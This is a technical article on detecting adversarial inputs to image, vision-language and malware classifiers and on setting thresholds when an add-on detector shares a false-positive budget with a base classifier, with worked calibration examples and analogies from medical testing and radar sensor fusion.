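Combining the scores usually helps, but not always. Against Square Attack, which changes square patches of an image by trial and error, the area under the ROC curve on CIFAR-10 was 0.85 for Recovery Testing, 0.97 for Logit-layer Testing and 0.96 for the combination. Against AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, all three were above 0.99.

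### Agreement under input changes

Logit-layer Testing needs the activations, but simpler tests of this kind can use only the classifier's outputs. The best-known is feature squeezing, which Xu, Evans and Qi introduced in 2017. It makes simplified copies of an image, for instance by reducing the number of colour levels or smoothing neighbouring pixels, and compares the classifier's output on the copies with its output on the original. A large difference suggests that the prediction depended on fine detail that the simplification removed. The method requires setting a threshold but not training a detector model.

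Fixed simplifications work much better on some images than on others. Shen, Bi and colleagues tested feature squeezing against the Carlini–Wagner attack in *Constructive Noise Defeats Adversarial Noise*. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it detected 85.90% of altered images in a ten-class set of fairly large photographs, but only 5.55% in CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller. The CIFAR-10 result is hardly better than flagging 5% of images at random.

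Shen and colleagues built a detector called Falcon that designs a disturbance for each image. Most attacks are designed to find the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, so they tend to stop just past the boundary between two classes, where a little extra noise can push the image back. In one example, noise of strength 0.1 changed the label of an adversarial image of a football, while the clean version kept its label up to a strength of about 2.4. Any strength between the two distinguishes the images. Ordinary random noise is a poor choice because it also disturbs the parts of a clean image that the classifier relies on.

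Falcon first compresses the image with one network and reconstructs it with another, both trained on clean images. Its noise pattern is the difference between the original and the reconstruction. This pattern is mostly edges and fine texture, and in an adversarial image it also includes part of the attacker's noise.

A third network then chooses the strength, σ. Its training loss is 1/σ plus 0.1 times the distance between the original and the noisy image, so the first term favours stronger noise and the second weaker noise. That distance depends only on σ and the size of the noise pattern, so the network learns to apply a faint pattern more strongly. Training does not check whether the base classifier still labels clean images correctly once the noise is added. Falcon can therefore work with a closed classifier, but it relies on the chosen strength suiting that classifier.

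Finally, Falcon compares the classifier's outputs before and after adding the noise:

score = (1 if the label changes, otherwise 0) + (1 − cosine similarity of the confidence scores).

The cosine similarity is 1 when the two sets of confidence scores have the same proportions and 0 when no class has a nonzero score in both. With the default threshold of 0.5, any change of label triggers an alarm, so the confidence scores matter only when the label stays the same. This may happen when an attack has made the classifier assign very high confidence to a wrong label.

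Falcon's noise pattern contributes more to detection than its choice of strength for each image. On ImageNet, at a false-positive rate of 5%, Falcon detected 90% of images from one strong attack, DSA. It detected at most 85% when every image got the same strength, and 51% when random noise replaced the pattern.

Falcon detects few attacks on types of image its networks weren't trained on. After training on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, it caught only 6% of attacked face images at a false-positive rate of 5%. After training on faces, it caught between 7% and 16% of attacked images in the three sets of object photographs. Falcon is not meant for attacks that ignore the limit on how much an image may change, such as a printed patch stuck on an object, because the resulting images may not lie near a boundary.

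Other detectors use altered copies differently. ShuffleDetect cuts the image into patches, shuffles them repeatedly and counts how often the prediction changes. BEYOND uses a separate pre-trained model to compare the image with altered copies. Rerunning the classifier many times is slow. Mizrahi and colleagues measured 115 seconds for ShuffleDetect, 4.9 for feature squeezing and 1.1 for their own method combined with DNR, using a batch of eight ImageNet images and a large classifier on a single processor thread.

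### Counting attack-related features

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and answers in text, which is harder for a detector to compare than a label. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes SAEgis, a detector that instead applies sparse autoencoders to the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to represent activations using a few features from a large dictionary and to reconstruct the activations from those features. SAEgis has 32,768 features at each layer where it is installed, and 64 of them are active for each image token (the model's representation of a small part of the image).

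The autoencoder trains on 500,000 ordinary samples. SAEgis then uses a small set of attacked images to find the features that respond to attacks. For each image, a feature gets the score

highest activation × log(1 + number of tokens where it is active).

The logarithm stops features that are active on many tokens from dominating. A feature with activation 5 on a single token scores 3.5 and one with activation 1 on 100 tokens scores 4.6, whereas without the logarithm they would score 5 and 100. SAEgis subtracts each feature's average score on clean images from its average on attacked ones and keeps the 256 features with the largest differences. Activation strength is used only in this selection. For a new image, SAEgis counts how many of the 256 features are active at each token, averages the counts over the image and raises an alarm if the average exceeds the threshold.

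The autoencoder's reconstruction error was not useful as a score because it was almost the same for clean and attacked images. This does not contradict Yun and colleagues' results, because Recovery Testing rebuilds one layer from a later one and so checks the relation between layers. The autoencoder rebuilds a layer from that layer's own activations, which it can do accurately even when they are unusual.

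SAEgis needs far fewer attack samples than EXE-scanner, but its accuracy can still depend on which attack produced them. In one test, SAEgis selected features using an older attack, then used them to detect images from a newer one. Features from the layer that passes image information to the language model caught only 35% of the newer attack's images, while features from the first layer of the vision component caught 91%. Early layers respond to edges and texture, which the two attacks seem to disturb in similar ways, but the attacks affect later layers differently. Averaging the counts from three layers raised the detection rate to 99%.

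A change in the type of image can also activate the selected features. The single-layer version, using features and a threshold from everyday photographs, caught 92 of 100 attacked medical images with a precision of 69.1%. It must therefore have flagged about 41 of the 100 clean ones, although the threshold was set to flag only 2%.

### Shared features and shared blind spots

If the base classifier and the add-on compute their scores from the same features, each model gives the same score to a malicious file and a benign file whose features are identical. The system then cannot catch the malicious file without also flagging the benign one. Training the add-on on different data doesn't change this.

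Files with similar but not identical features are less of a problem, since two models trained on different data can learn different boundaries between malicious and benign. EXE-scanner caught many files that an EMBER-based classifier had missed, even though both models used the same features. But an attack that makes a file's EMBER features look benign removes evidence from both models, so they are more likely to fail together than two models that use separate evidence.

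The DOS header attacks show how separate evidence can help. Kozak and colleagues built them against MalConv, a neural network that takes a file's raw bytes as input. MalConv alone caught 45% of the FullDOS files, and adding EXE-scanner raised this to 83%. The attack left no trace for EXE-scanner to detect, but it barely changed the features EXE-scanner uses, so the files still resembled malware. If the base classifier already uses EMBER features, an add-on would need different features to gain the same advantage. Alasmary and colleagues (2020) used the graph of a program's loops and branches, but tested it on a limited range of alterations, as Kozak and colleagues note.

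For images, Yun and colleagues' detector takes all its evidence from the base classifier. If an attack could make an image's activations match those of a clean image from the wrong class at every layer, Recovery Testing and Logit-layer Testing would measure nothing unusual. Falcon generates its noise independently but still depends on how the base classifier responds to it, and an adversarial image far from any decision boundary could keep its wrong label and high confidence after the noise is added. BEYOND's separate model makes it more independent of the base classifier but also makes the add-on much larger.

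### Access, attack data and cost

| Detector | Access to the base classifier | Attack samples | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXE-scanner | verdicts | 119,411 altered files | one feature extraction and one prediction per file |
| Feature squeezing | confidence scores | none | 4 queries per image |
| Falcon | labels and confidence scores | none | 2 queries per image and three small networks |
| Auxiliary blocks with DNR | activations | none | one run of the classifier; 0.65 to 8.1 million extra parameters |
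| Yun and colleagues' combined score | activations and outputs | none | one extra run per transformation, up to six; 2.59 million extra parameters |
| SAEgis | activations at one to three layers | 100 images; 10 gave fairly good results | one autoencoder per layer, trained on 500,000 samples |

The number of queries matters most when the classifier runs on someone else's servers. On a local classifier, Shen and colleagues measured about 0.01 seconds per image for feature squeezing and 0.20 for Falcon. With Baidu's online service, feature squeezing was the slower of the two, at 2.80 seconds against 1.60 for Falcon, because each query had to cross the network.

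EXE-scanner is the only detector in the table that can be used unmodified with a closed antivirus product that returns only a verdict. Falcon also worked with labels alone, losing about three to five percentage points of detection without confidence scores, but its noise is designed for images, and Shen and colleagues tested it only on images. Even with access to the model, Recovery Testing can't be used on the base classifier in most of Kozak and colleagues' experiments, because that classifier is a set of decision trees and has no layers to rebuild.

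## Setting the detector's threshold once the base threshold is fixed

When an operator cannot move the base threshold, or prefers not to because customers rely on the current verdicts, only the add-on's threshold is left to set. The right value depends on how many false alarms the base classifier already raises and which files trigger them.

### The system's false-positive rate

Let *b* be the base classifier's false-positive rate. Under the OR rule, the add-on can change the verdict only on the remaining share of benign inputs, 1 − *b*, which the base classifier passes. If the add-on flags a share *q* of those passed inputs, the system's false-positive rate *F* is

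F = b + (1 − b)q.

The second term is the added false-positive rate.

The same rule applies when doctors give a second test only to people whose first test was negative. In *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022) modelled a rapid antigen test for COVID-19 followed by a PCR test for everyone who tested negative. They assumed independent errors and false-positive rates of 3% for the antigen test and 2% for the PCR test. Among 80,000 uninfected people, the antigen test wrongly flags 2,400. The PCR test then flags 2% of the other 77,600, or 1,552 more. The total is 3,952, or 4.94%, which matches the formula's 3% plus 97% of 2%.

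To find how many false alarms the add-on may raise, the operator sets *F* to the false-positive budget and solves for *q*:

q = (F − b) / (1 − b).

With a budget of 0.1% and a base rate of 0.04%, the add-on may flag a fraction *q* of about 0.06% of the benign inputs that reach it. If the base rate equals the budget, *q* is zero. If the base rate is higher, *q* is negative, so no add-on threshold can meet the budget.

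### Why q has to come from the passed inputs

An add-on's documentation usually gives its false-positive rate on all benign inputs, *s*. Using *s* in place of *q* is correct only if the add-on is equally likely to flag a benign input whether or not the base classifier flagged it. This is unlikely for two malware detectors, because they can both flag the same unusual but harmless program.

*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) reports counts from patients with bowel symptoms who took the same stool test for blood twice. Of these patients, 1,299 did not have cancer.

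| People without cancer | Second test positive | Second test negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test positive | 63 | 66 | 129 |
| First test negative | 48 | 1,122 | 1,170 |
| Total | 111 | 1,188 | 1,299 |

The second test flagged 8.5% of all these people, including 49% of those the first test had flagged but only 4.1% of those the first test had passed. The correct value of *q* is 4.1%, which gives a combined false-positive rate of 13.6%. Using 8.5% would give 17.6%. Fanshawe and colleagues estimated 18.9% when they used only the first test's results and assumed independence.

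They also show how to write the combined error rates in terms of the correlation between the two tests. For false positives under the OR rule, this becomes

F = b + s − bs − ρ√(b(1 − b)s(1 − s)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' alarms on benign inputs. Suppose the base classifier and the add-on each flag 0.1% of benign files. If their alarms are independent, they share only about one false alarm per million benign files, and the system's rate is almost exactly 0.2%. With a correlation of 0.5 it is 0.15%, and with a correlation of 1 it is 0.1%. An operator who knows only the two separate rates cannot tell which of these applies.

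If the models tend to make the same mistakes, using *s* for *q* makes the threshold too strict. The system stays within its budget but misses attacks it could have caught. The opposite error, setting the threshold too loose, is small at low base rates. The add-on cannot flag more passed files than it flags in total, so the added false-positive rate cannot exceed *s*.

### The procedure

Kozak and colleagues set EXE-scanner's threshold by fixing the base threshold first, keeping all the base classifier's alarms, and replacing its benign verdicts with EXE-scanner's scores. For a calibration set of *N* benign files, the procedure is:

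1. Fix the base threshold and run the base classifier on all *N* files.
2. Multiply *N* by the budget and round down to get *K*, the number of false alarms allowed. If the base classifier raises more than *K*, stop, because no add-on threshold can meet the budget.
3. Give every file that the base classifier flags an infinite score, so that it stays above any threshold.
4. Give every other file the add-on's score.
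5. Sort the files from the highest score to the lowest and set the add-on's threshold just above the score in place *K* + 1.

Suppose the calibration set has 1,000 benign files and the budget is 0.5%, so *K* is 5. The base classifier flags three files.

| File | Base classifier | Add-on's score | Score used for sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 0.99 | infinite |
| 2 | alarm | 0.95 | infinite |
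| 3 | alarm | 0.40 | infinite |
| 4 | pass | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 5 | pass | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 6 | pass | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| the other 994 | pass | below 0.88 | below 0.88 |

The sixth-highest score is 0.88, so the threshold goes just above it. The add-on flags files 4 and 5, and the system raises five false alarms.

If the operator instead subtracted 0.3% from 0.5% and calibrated the add-on to flag 0.2% of all 1,000 files, the threshold would go just above 0.95, and the add-on would flag only files 1 and 4. The base classifier already flags file 1, so the system would raise four false alarms, one fewer than allowed. The add-on would also miss any malware it scores between 0.88 and 0.95. If the operator ignored the base classifier and gave the add-on the full 0.5%, the add-on would flag files 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6. Together with file 3, that makes six false alarms, one more than allowed.

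*SLIFER* (Ponte, Trizna and colleagues, 2024) measured how false alarms add up when thresholds are chosen separately. Its pipeline checks each Windows program with signature rules, then MalConv, then a decision-tree model using EMBER features, and finally Nebula, a model that examines the program's behaviour in an emulator. It stops at the first alarm. Each learned model's threshold was calibrated separately to a 1% false-positive rate. On 10,000 benign files, the signature rules alone flagged 0.89%, MalConv 4.8%, the decision-tree model 0.28% and Nebula 0.78%, while the whole pipeline flagged 6.4%. Most of the excess came from MalConv, which exceeded its 1% target on these files. But the stages also shared few false alarms, since their separate rates sum to about 6.8%, close to the pipeline's 6.4%. Adding Nebula raised the pipeline's rate from 5.8% to 6.4%, so roughly three-quarters of Nebula's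 false alarms were on files that no earlier stage had flagged.

The procedure also needs a rule for files that the add-on cannot score. On another of SLIFER's datasets, extracting the EMBER features failed for 5.4% of files, most of them benign. The decision-tree model's false-positive rate was 0.41% if such files passed and 12% if they raised an alarm. Ponte and colleagues therefore let them pass, which in step 4 means giving them the lowest possible score. Attackers can benefit from this choice. When Ponte and colleagues ran malware altered with GAMMA through SLIFER, 14% of the files got past every stage, about half of them because the analysis failed.

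### How EXE-scanner's base classifier spent the budget

Kozak and colleagues calibrated on the earlier of their two test sets, which has 24,202 benign files and 16,323 malicious ones. A 1% budget allows 242 false alarms. They do not report how many false alarms the base classifier raised, but the number can be calculated from its detection rate and its precision, the share of alarms that are correct.

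| | Base classifier | With EXE-scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 91.14% | 96.73% |
| Malicious files caught | 14,877 | 15,789 |
| Precision | 98.40% | 98.49% |
| All alarms | 15,119 | 16,031 |
| False alarms | 242 | 242 |

Rounding in the published percentages does not affect the result, since 242 is the only whole number that fits either column. The base classifier had used the entire false-alarm budget before EXE-scanner examined any files, so *b* equals *F* and *q* is zero in the formula. EXE-scanner's threshold therefore had to be higher than its scores for all 23,960 benign files that the base classifier had passed. The same calculation at the stricter settings shows that the base classifier used all 24 false alarms allowed at 0.1% and both allowed at 0.01%.

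EXE-scanner still caught 912 of the 1,446 malicious files that the base classifier had missed at the 1% setting. An add-on can thus be useful even when it is allowed no false alarms of its own, provided that many altered files score higher than every benign file.

The calibration also explains one of the main results in favour of EXE-scanner. Kozak and colleagues counted no goodware flips for it at any setting, compared with 56 for fine-tuning and 154 for full retraining at 1%. Those models also had 1% thresholds, but they could raise false alarms on benign files that the base classifier had passed. EXE-scanner had to keep the base classifier's 242 false alarms, and its threshold was set so that it could add none on these files. The zero count therefore does not show how the add-on would behave on other files.

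The later test set is better evidence because Kozak and colleagues kept the old thresholds for it. EXE-scanner again flipped no benign files to malicious, out of 30,514 newer ones. But at the 1% setting it raised the detection rate only from 70.75% to 70.87%, so it flagged very few files of any kind. The system's false-positive rate was 3.51% with or without the add-on, because the base classifier's rate had drifted well above 1%.

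### Moving the add-on to another base classifier

Kozak and colleagues attached EXE-scanner to ten commercial antivirus engines and kept the thresholds from the original pairing. With the "1%" threshold, EXE-scanner caused four goodware flips with every engine on a set of 24,202 benign files. It had previously caused none on the same files. With the "0.1%" and "0.01%" thresholds, it caused no goodware flips with any engine.

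They do not explain the four flips, but the calibration suggests a likely reason. At the "1%" threshold, EXE-scanner flagged none of the benign files that the original base classifier had passed, so any benign file in the set that scores above this threshold should be one of the 242 that the base classifier had flagged. Four of those 242 probably score above it. Because the base classifier had already flagged them, their EXE-scanner scores did not affect the threshold during calibration. The antivirus engines passed all four, so EXE-scanner's alarms on them became new false alarms. This would also explain why the count is the same for all ten engines, since EXE-scanner's score for a file does not depend on which engine examined it first.

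The results at the stricter thresholds fit this explanation. At 0.1%, the original base classifier passes 218 more benign files than at 1%, and EXE-scanner's threshold must also be above its scores for those files. If the highest-scoring of the four files is among them, the new threshold is above the scores of all four.

Kozak and colleagues describe the increase in false alarms as minimal, at four files, or 0.017% of the benign set. That is fair if the limit on false alarms is 1%. But four files are about a sixth of the false alarms allowed under a 0.1% limit, and 1.7 times the number allowed under a 0.01% limit.

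The transferred threshold can also be too strict. One engine had a false-positive rate of 0.15%, or about 36 benign files. Under a 1% budget, an operator using that engine could accept about 206 more false alarms, and *q* would be 0.85% instead of zero. Recalibrating would lower EXE-scanner's threshold and probably catch more malware. The "1%" label describes the original system's total false-positive rate, so it is a poor guide to how often EXE-scanner raises false alarms with another base classifier.

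An add-on's threshold therefore depends on the base classifier and its threshold, so an operator who changes either has to repeat the procedure. The operator only has to run a set of benign files through the updated base classifier and collect the add-on's scores for the files the classifier passes, without retraining the add-on.

A vendor selling one add-on to many customers may be unable to do this for each of them. The vendor could instead calibrate the add-on on all benign files, including those that some base classifier would flag. Since the added false-positive rate cannot exceed *s*, the resulting limit on new false alarms applies to any base classifier on the same files. The drawback is a stricter threshold. With the ten engines, moving from the "1%" threshold to the "0.1%" one removed the four false alarms but lowered the detection rate by 0.3 to 5.2 percentage points. For the engine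 with a 0.15% false-positive rate, the drop was 2.9 points. At that rate, in the earlier stream of 80,000 benign files and 1,000 malicious ones, the looser threshold would catch 29 more malicious files but add about 13 false alarms. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because most of the malware in this test set is adversarial.

SLIFER's thresholds also changed considerably when Ponte and colleagues tuned them together. MalConv's rose from 0.5 to 0.76, the decision-tree model's fell from 0.82 to 0.44, and Nebula's from 0.97 to 0.70. The search maximised the F1 score, which balances precision and detection rate, rather than aiming for a fixed false-positive budget. Ponte and colleagues call the improvement negligible. The search may have missed the best combination, since 0.44 was the lowest threshold it tried.

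### The first stage sets a floor

Under the OR rule, the add-on can only add alarms, so the system's false-positive rate can never be lower than the base classifier's. This is a particular problem when the first stage has no threshold to raise. Signature rules, for example, either match a file or do not, so they have no score to adjust. In *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) placed about 2,700 public signature rules in front of a learned model and trained that model only on files the rules had not recognised.

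| | Current files | Later files |
|---|---|---|
| Benign files | 4,162 | 10,000 |
| False alarms from the rules | 40 (0.96%) | 89 (0.89%) |
| False alarms left for the model at a 1% budget | 1 | 11 |
| False alarms allowed at a 0.1% budget | 4 | 10 |
| Malware caught by the rules | 23% | 34% |

With a false-positive budget of 1%, the rules use nearly all of the budget but catch at most a third of the malware. The system cannot meet a budget of 0.1%, however good the learned model is, because the rules alone exceed it. The ROC curves of the combined systems are flat until the false-positive rate reaches almost 1%, and the learned model's threshold matters only above that rate.

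Even with so little room, a decision-tree model placed after the rules did about as well at a 1% false-positive rate as one trained on all the data and used alone, and it did better on the later files. The support vector machine needed a slightly higher false-positive rate to match its standalone counterpart. Ponte and colleagues also found that the decision trees gave some files a score of exactly 1, so no threshold on a scale ending at 1 could let those files pass. First-stage alarms would tie with these files if they also scored 1, which the infinite score in step 3 prevents.

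The commercial engines in Kozak and colleagues' experiments also set a floor on the false-positive rate. Their rates ranged from 0.10% to 0.44% on the 24,202 benign files. Nine of the ten engines already exceeded a 0.1% budget, and the tenth had room for at most one more false alarm.

The operator can lower the floor only by removing false alarms from the first stage. Ponte and colleagues did not select their rules for precision, and they note that doing so might have improved the results. They checked the false alarms against VirusTotal and found legitimate Python installers, but also files that a few antivirus engines flagged and "grayware", programs that are unwanted but not clearly malicious. Some of the floor may therefore come from doubtful labels. They also used an allowlist of file fingerprints to identify known Windows system files as benign. It recognised 249 benign files in the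 current test set but none in the later one, so it helps only with programs that someone has already listed. If a closed product lets its operator add exceptions, an allowlist can lower the base rate without access to the model, and the add-on can then raise one more false alarm for each one the allowlist removes.

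## Dividing the false-positive budget between the two thresholds

An operator who can move both thresholds must decide how much of the false-positive budget each model gets. Raising the base threshold removes some of the base classifier's false alarms, which lets the add-on produce that many more. This is worthwhile if the add-on catches more malware with those false alarms than the base classifier did.

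Let *t*₁ be the base threshold and *t*₂ the add-on's. The problem is to

maximise D(t₁, t₂) subject to F(t₁, t₂) ≤ B,

where *B* is the budget, *F* is the system's false-positive rate, b + (1 − b)q under the OR rule, and *D* is the share of malicious files that raise an alarm. If a share π of the malicious files is adversarial, then

D = (1 − π) × ordinary malware detection rate + π × adversarial malware detection rate.

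### The last false alarm

At the best pair of thresholds, the last false alarm spent on either model must buy the same amount of extra detection. Suppose that lowering the base threshold slightly adds one false alarm and catches three more malicious files, while lowering the add-on's threshold adds one and catches five. The operator can then raise the base threshold, lower the add-on's, and catch two more files at the same false-positive rate. Further exchanges usually gain less, and they stop paying when

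(∂D/∂t₁) / (∂F/∂t₁) = (∂D/∂t₂) / (∂F/∂t₂).

Both sides count only alarms that the other model does not already raise. If allowing even the add-on's first false alarm adds fewer detections than allowing the base classifier's last one, the two sides never become equal and the add-on should get none of the budget.

The base classifier that Kozak and colleagues used gained less detection from each additional false alarm at looser thresholds. Moving from the 0.01% setting to the 0.1% setting allowed 22 more false alarms and raised the detection rate on ordinary malware by 15.0 percentage points, or 0.68 points per false alarm. Moving from 0.1% to 1% allowed 218 more false alarms and raised the rate by another 38.4 points, or 0.18 points per false alarm.

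Solving the equation doesn't always give the best thresholds. *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997), a survey of how to combine detectors, warns that the usual method based on the equation can fail when the curve of achievable detection and false-positive rates isn't concave. With only two models, the operator can search directly. For each candidate base threshold, the calibration procedure gives the loosest add-on threshold that the budget allows. The operator measures *D* for each pair of thresholds and keeps the best pair. This search needs labelled malware of both kinds as well as benign files.

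An operator who knows only the two separate false-positive rates can't run the search but can still choose a safe split. The OR rate is at most the sum of the two rates, a limit that *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* also gives for medical tests. Two models at 1% each therefore have a combined rate between 1% and 2%, or 1.99% if their errors are independent. Giving each model half the budget keeps the system within it however much their false positives overlap, though a large overlap can leave up to half the budget unused. An equal split has no other special merit, and Viswanathan and Varshney cite examples in which even two identical detectors work best with different thresholds.

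### A worked split

In this invented example, the budget is 1,000 false alarms per 100,000 benign files. The add-on's share includes only the false alarms it adds. The last three columns give the system's detection rate on all malware at three proportions of adversarial malware.

| False alarms, base / add-on | Ordinary malware caught | Adversarial malware caught | 1% adversarial | 30% adversarial | 50% adversarial |
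|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 / 0 | 92% | 70% | **91.8%** | 85.4% | 81.0% |
| 900 / 100 | 91.5% | 84.7% | 91.4% | **89.5%** | 88.1% |
| 500 / 500 | 89% | 89% | 89.0% | 89.0% | **89.0%** |

Giving the add-on its first 100 false alarms lowers detection of ordinary malware by half a point and raises detection of adversarial malware by 14.7 points. Giving it another 400 lowers ordinary detection by a further 2.5 points and raises adversarial detection by only 4.3. The 1,000/0 split is best when less than about 3.3% of malware is adversarial, the 900/100 split is best from there to about 37%, and the 500/500 split is best above that.

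The operator may not know the adversarial share, because successful adversarial files go unnoticed. Research test sets are a poor guide to it. In Kozak and colleagues' earlier test set, 88% of the malware is adversarial, so an operator who tuned the example system on that mix would choose 500/500. If only 1% of the malware in real traffic were adversarial, that choice would lose 2.8 percentage points of detection. But the 500/500 split catches 89% of malware whatever the mix, while the 1,000/0 split could fall to 70% if attackers switched to altered files. An operator with no estimate of the share might reasonably accept the 2.8-point loss for that protection. If missing one kind of file does more harm than missing the other, the operator can weight the two detection rates by harm as well as by frequency.

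*Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (Kim, Kim and Woo, 2026) describes a competition entry that combined a detector of AI-generated images with a detector of manipulated faces. The entry labelled an image fake if either detector gave it a probability of being fake above 0.5. Kim, Kim and Woo then added a second rule, which also labelled an image fake if both probabilities exceeded a much lower threshold. They chose that threshold using the wrong mix of images, 2,000 real and 5,000 fake.

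| Lower threshold | Extra fakes caught | Extra false alarms | Detection gained since the row above | False-positive rate added since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 74 | 13 | 1.5 points | 0.7 points |
| 0.10 | 356 | 94 | 5.6 points | 4.1 points |
| 0.06 | 578 | 173 | 4.4 points | 4.0 points |
| 0.04 | 825 | 392 | 4.9 points | 11.0 points |

They chose 0.04 because it gave the largest surplus of extra fakes caught over extra false alarms (433). As they later pointed out, the surplus was large only because fakes outnumbered real images. The rule caught an additional 16.5% of the fakes but wrongly flagged an additional 19.6% of the real images. The step from 0.06 to 0.04 caused the problem, because it raised the false-positive rate by more than twice as much as the detection rate.

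In the competition, the system correctly labelled only 43% of one set of real images and 57% of another. The extra rule probably caused less than half of those errors. If it flagged another 20% of real images there too, the two detectors' own thresholds of 0.5 caused the remaining errors.

### Malware flips or a larger budget

Raising the base threshold to free some of the false-positive budget for the add-on can cause malware flips. In the worked example, moving from 1,000/0 to 900/100 lowers the detection rate on ordinary malware by 0.5 points, and moving to 500/500 lowers it by 3 points. In a stream of 80,000 benign files and 1,000 malicious ones, with 1% of the malware adversarial, the first move causes at least 5 malware flips and the second at least 30. The true numbers could be higher, because newly caught files offset some of the flips in the detection rate.

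The losses can be much larger with a real classifier. When Kozak and colleagues lowered their base classifier's false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1%, it stopped detecting 742 of the 1,930 ordinary malicious files in the earlier test set. If an operator made the same change to free budget for an add-on, each of those 742 files that the add-on also missed would become a malware flip. At the 0.1% setting, EXE-scanner caught only about 145 of the 918 ordinary malicious files that the base classifier missed, with no additional false alarms allowed. It would probably have caught more with the 218 false alarms that the change would free under a 1% budget, but Kozak and colleagues did not test such a split.

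A smaller shift reduces the base classifier's detection rate less. If that rate rises more and more slowly as the false-positive rate grows, giving up the last tenth of a 1% budget lowers detection by at most a ninth of the 38.4-point drop, or 4.3 points.

The alternative is to keep the base threshold and openly enlarge the budget. In the worked example, the operator could let the base classifier keep its 1,000 false alarms and run the add-on at its threshold from the 900/100 split. The system would then raise at most 1,100 false alarms per 100,000 benign files. Because it would raise every alarm that either split raises, it would catch at least 92% of ordinary malware and 84.7% of adversarial malware, and it would cause no malware flips. In the stream of 81,000 files, it would raise up to 80 more false alarms to avoid about 5 malware flips, or up to about 16 for each flip avoided.

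If the budget reflects how many alarms analysts can review, enlarging it may only make them review each one less carefully. If it is a rough figure not tied to a real limit, a small increase may well be better than letting known malware through. Either way, the operator should compare the combined system with the base classifier alone at the same 1.1% false-positive rate. Using the base classifier at 1% instead would credit the add-on with detections that lowering the base threshold might have produced on its own.

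### The best alarm region

The OR rule checks only whether each score reaches its threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, among all rules based on the two scores with the same false-positive rate, the one that catches the most malware raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds a fixed cutoff. For each pair of scores, this ratio is the share of malicious files with that pair divided by the share of benign files with it.

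Flagging the files with a given pair of scores yields some detections and uses some of the false-positive budget. The operator therefore starts with the pairs that yield the most detections per false positive and stops when the budget runs out. The following invented table divides 1,000 malicious and 100,000 benign files by their scores from the two models. Each cell gives the number of malicious files, then the number of benign ones.

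| | Add-on score low | Add-on score medium | Add-on score high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Base score high** | 90 / 150 | 200 / 40 | 400 / 10 |
| **Base score medium** | 30 / 1,400 | 80 / 100 | 100 / 50 |
| **Base score low** | 20 / 96,500 | 30 / 1,500 | 50 / 250 |

With a budget of 500 false alarms, the best OR rule flags the top row and the right-hand column. It catches 840 malicious files and uses the whole budget. But the bottom right cell contains only 50 malicious files and adds 250 false alarms, while the centre cell contains 80 and would add 100. Flagging the centre cell instead of the bottom right one raises the catch to 870 and lowers false alarms to 350.

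An OR rule can't make that swap. On a plot of one score against the other, the files it passes fill a rectangle, with a corner where the two thresholds meet. A file just inside that corner passes even though both its scores are fairly high. The best boundary is usually a curve that cuts across the corner.

The OR rule misses malware whose two scores both fall just below their thresholds. How much this matters depends on whether the same malware tends to raise both scores. Let L₁ and L₂ be the likelihood ratios of the base score and the add-on score taken separately. If the same malicious files tend to raise both scores, and the scores are otherwise independent, the joint likelihood ratio is L₁ × L₂. Two moderately high scores can then be as strong evidence of malware as one very high score, but the OR rule doesn't combine them.

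An add-on is meant for a different situation, in which ordinary malware raises only the base score and adversarial malware raises only the add-on's. Assuming the scores are independent within each kind of file, the joint ratio becomes

(1 − π)L₁ + πL₂.

When one term is much larger than the other, the sum is close to the larger term, so it exceeds the cutoff at about the point where either term does. The OR rule is then nearly optimal if the first model's threshold is set where (1 − π)L₁ equals the cutoff and the second's where πL₂ does. Equivalently, the last false alarm allowed to either model must add the same amount of detection. EXE-scanner lies between the two cases, because it also responds to the original malware inside an altered file.

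### Learning the combination

The operator never knows the true likelihood ratio but can train a third model, such as a logistic regression, to estimate it from the two scores. That model can flag files in the centre cell but not those in the bottom right, and it leaves only one threshold to calibrate.

It also loses some of the advantages of an add-on. It needs the base classifier's score, which a closed product may not provide. Its training data must contain ordinary and adversarial malware in realistic proportions, or it learns the wrong trade-off between them. The operator has to refit it whenever either model changes. Letting it overrule the base classifier's alarms also brings back malware flips.

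A learned combination may also be easier to fool. Under the OR rule, a file has to score below both thresholds to avoid being flagged. If the combination adds the scores, an attacker can offset a high add-on score by lowering the base score further.

The operator can keep every alarm from the base classifier and apply the learned model only to files that the base classifier passes. This prevents the learned model from clearing malware that the base classifier caught. The learned model can still catch files that score moderately high on both the base classifier and the detector, but it can't free up false-positive budget by cancelling the base classifier's false alarms.

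### Radar stations and paired medical tests

The mathematics of sharing a false-alarm budget comes from research on sensor networks. A radar station with a slow connection, for example, may send headquarters only a verdict instead of all its measurements. Tenney and Sandell (1981), in *Detection with Distributed Sensors*, extended statistical detection theory to this case by treating the sensors as a team. In their two-sensor problem, as Viswanathan and Varshney present it, each sensor should compare its own likelihood ratio with a threshold, but the best threshold for one depends on the threshold of the other, so setting them separately doesn't generally give the best team performance.

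Chair and Varshney derived the rule for combining the sensors' verdicts in 1986. *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* notes that Tenney and Sandell had not designed this rule. It is a weighted vote in which each sensor's weight depends on how often it misses a target and how often it raises a false alarm. For two models that each return only a verdict, the sensible ways to combine them are the OR rule and the AND rule.

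These results assume that the sensors' measurements are independent once it is known whether a target is present. Two malware detectors that use the same features violate this assumption. Viswanathan and Varshney report that when the measurements are dependent, the best test at each sensor may not be a threshold on its own likelihood ratio, and that finding the best solution is generally intractable. A search over *t*₁ and *t*₂ therefore finds the best pair of thresholds, but another kind of rule might do better.

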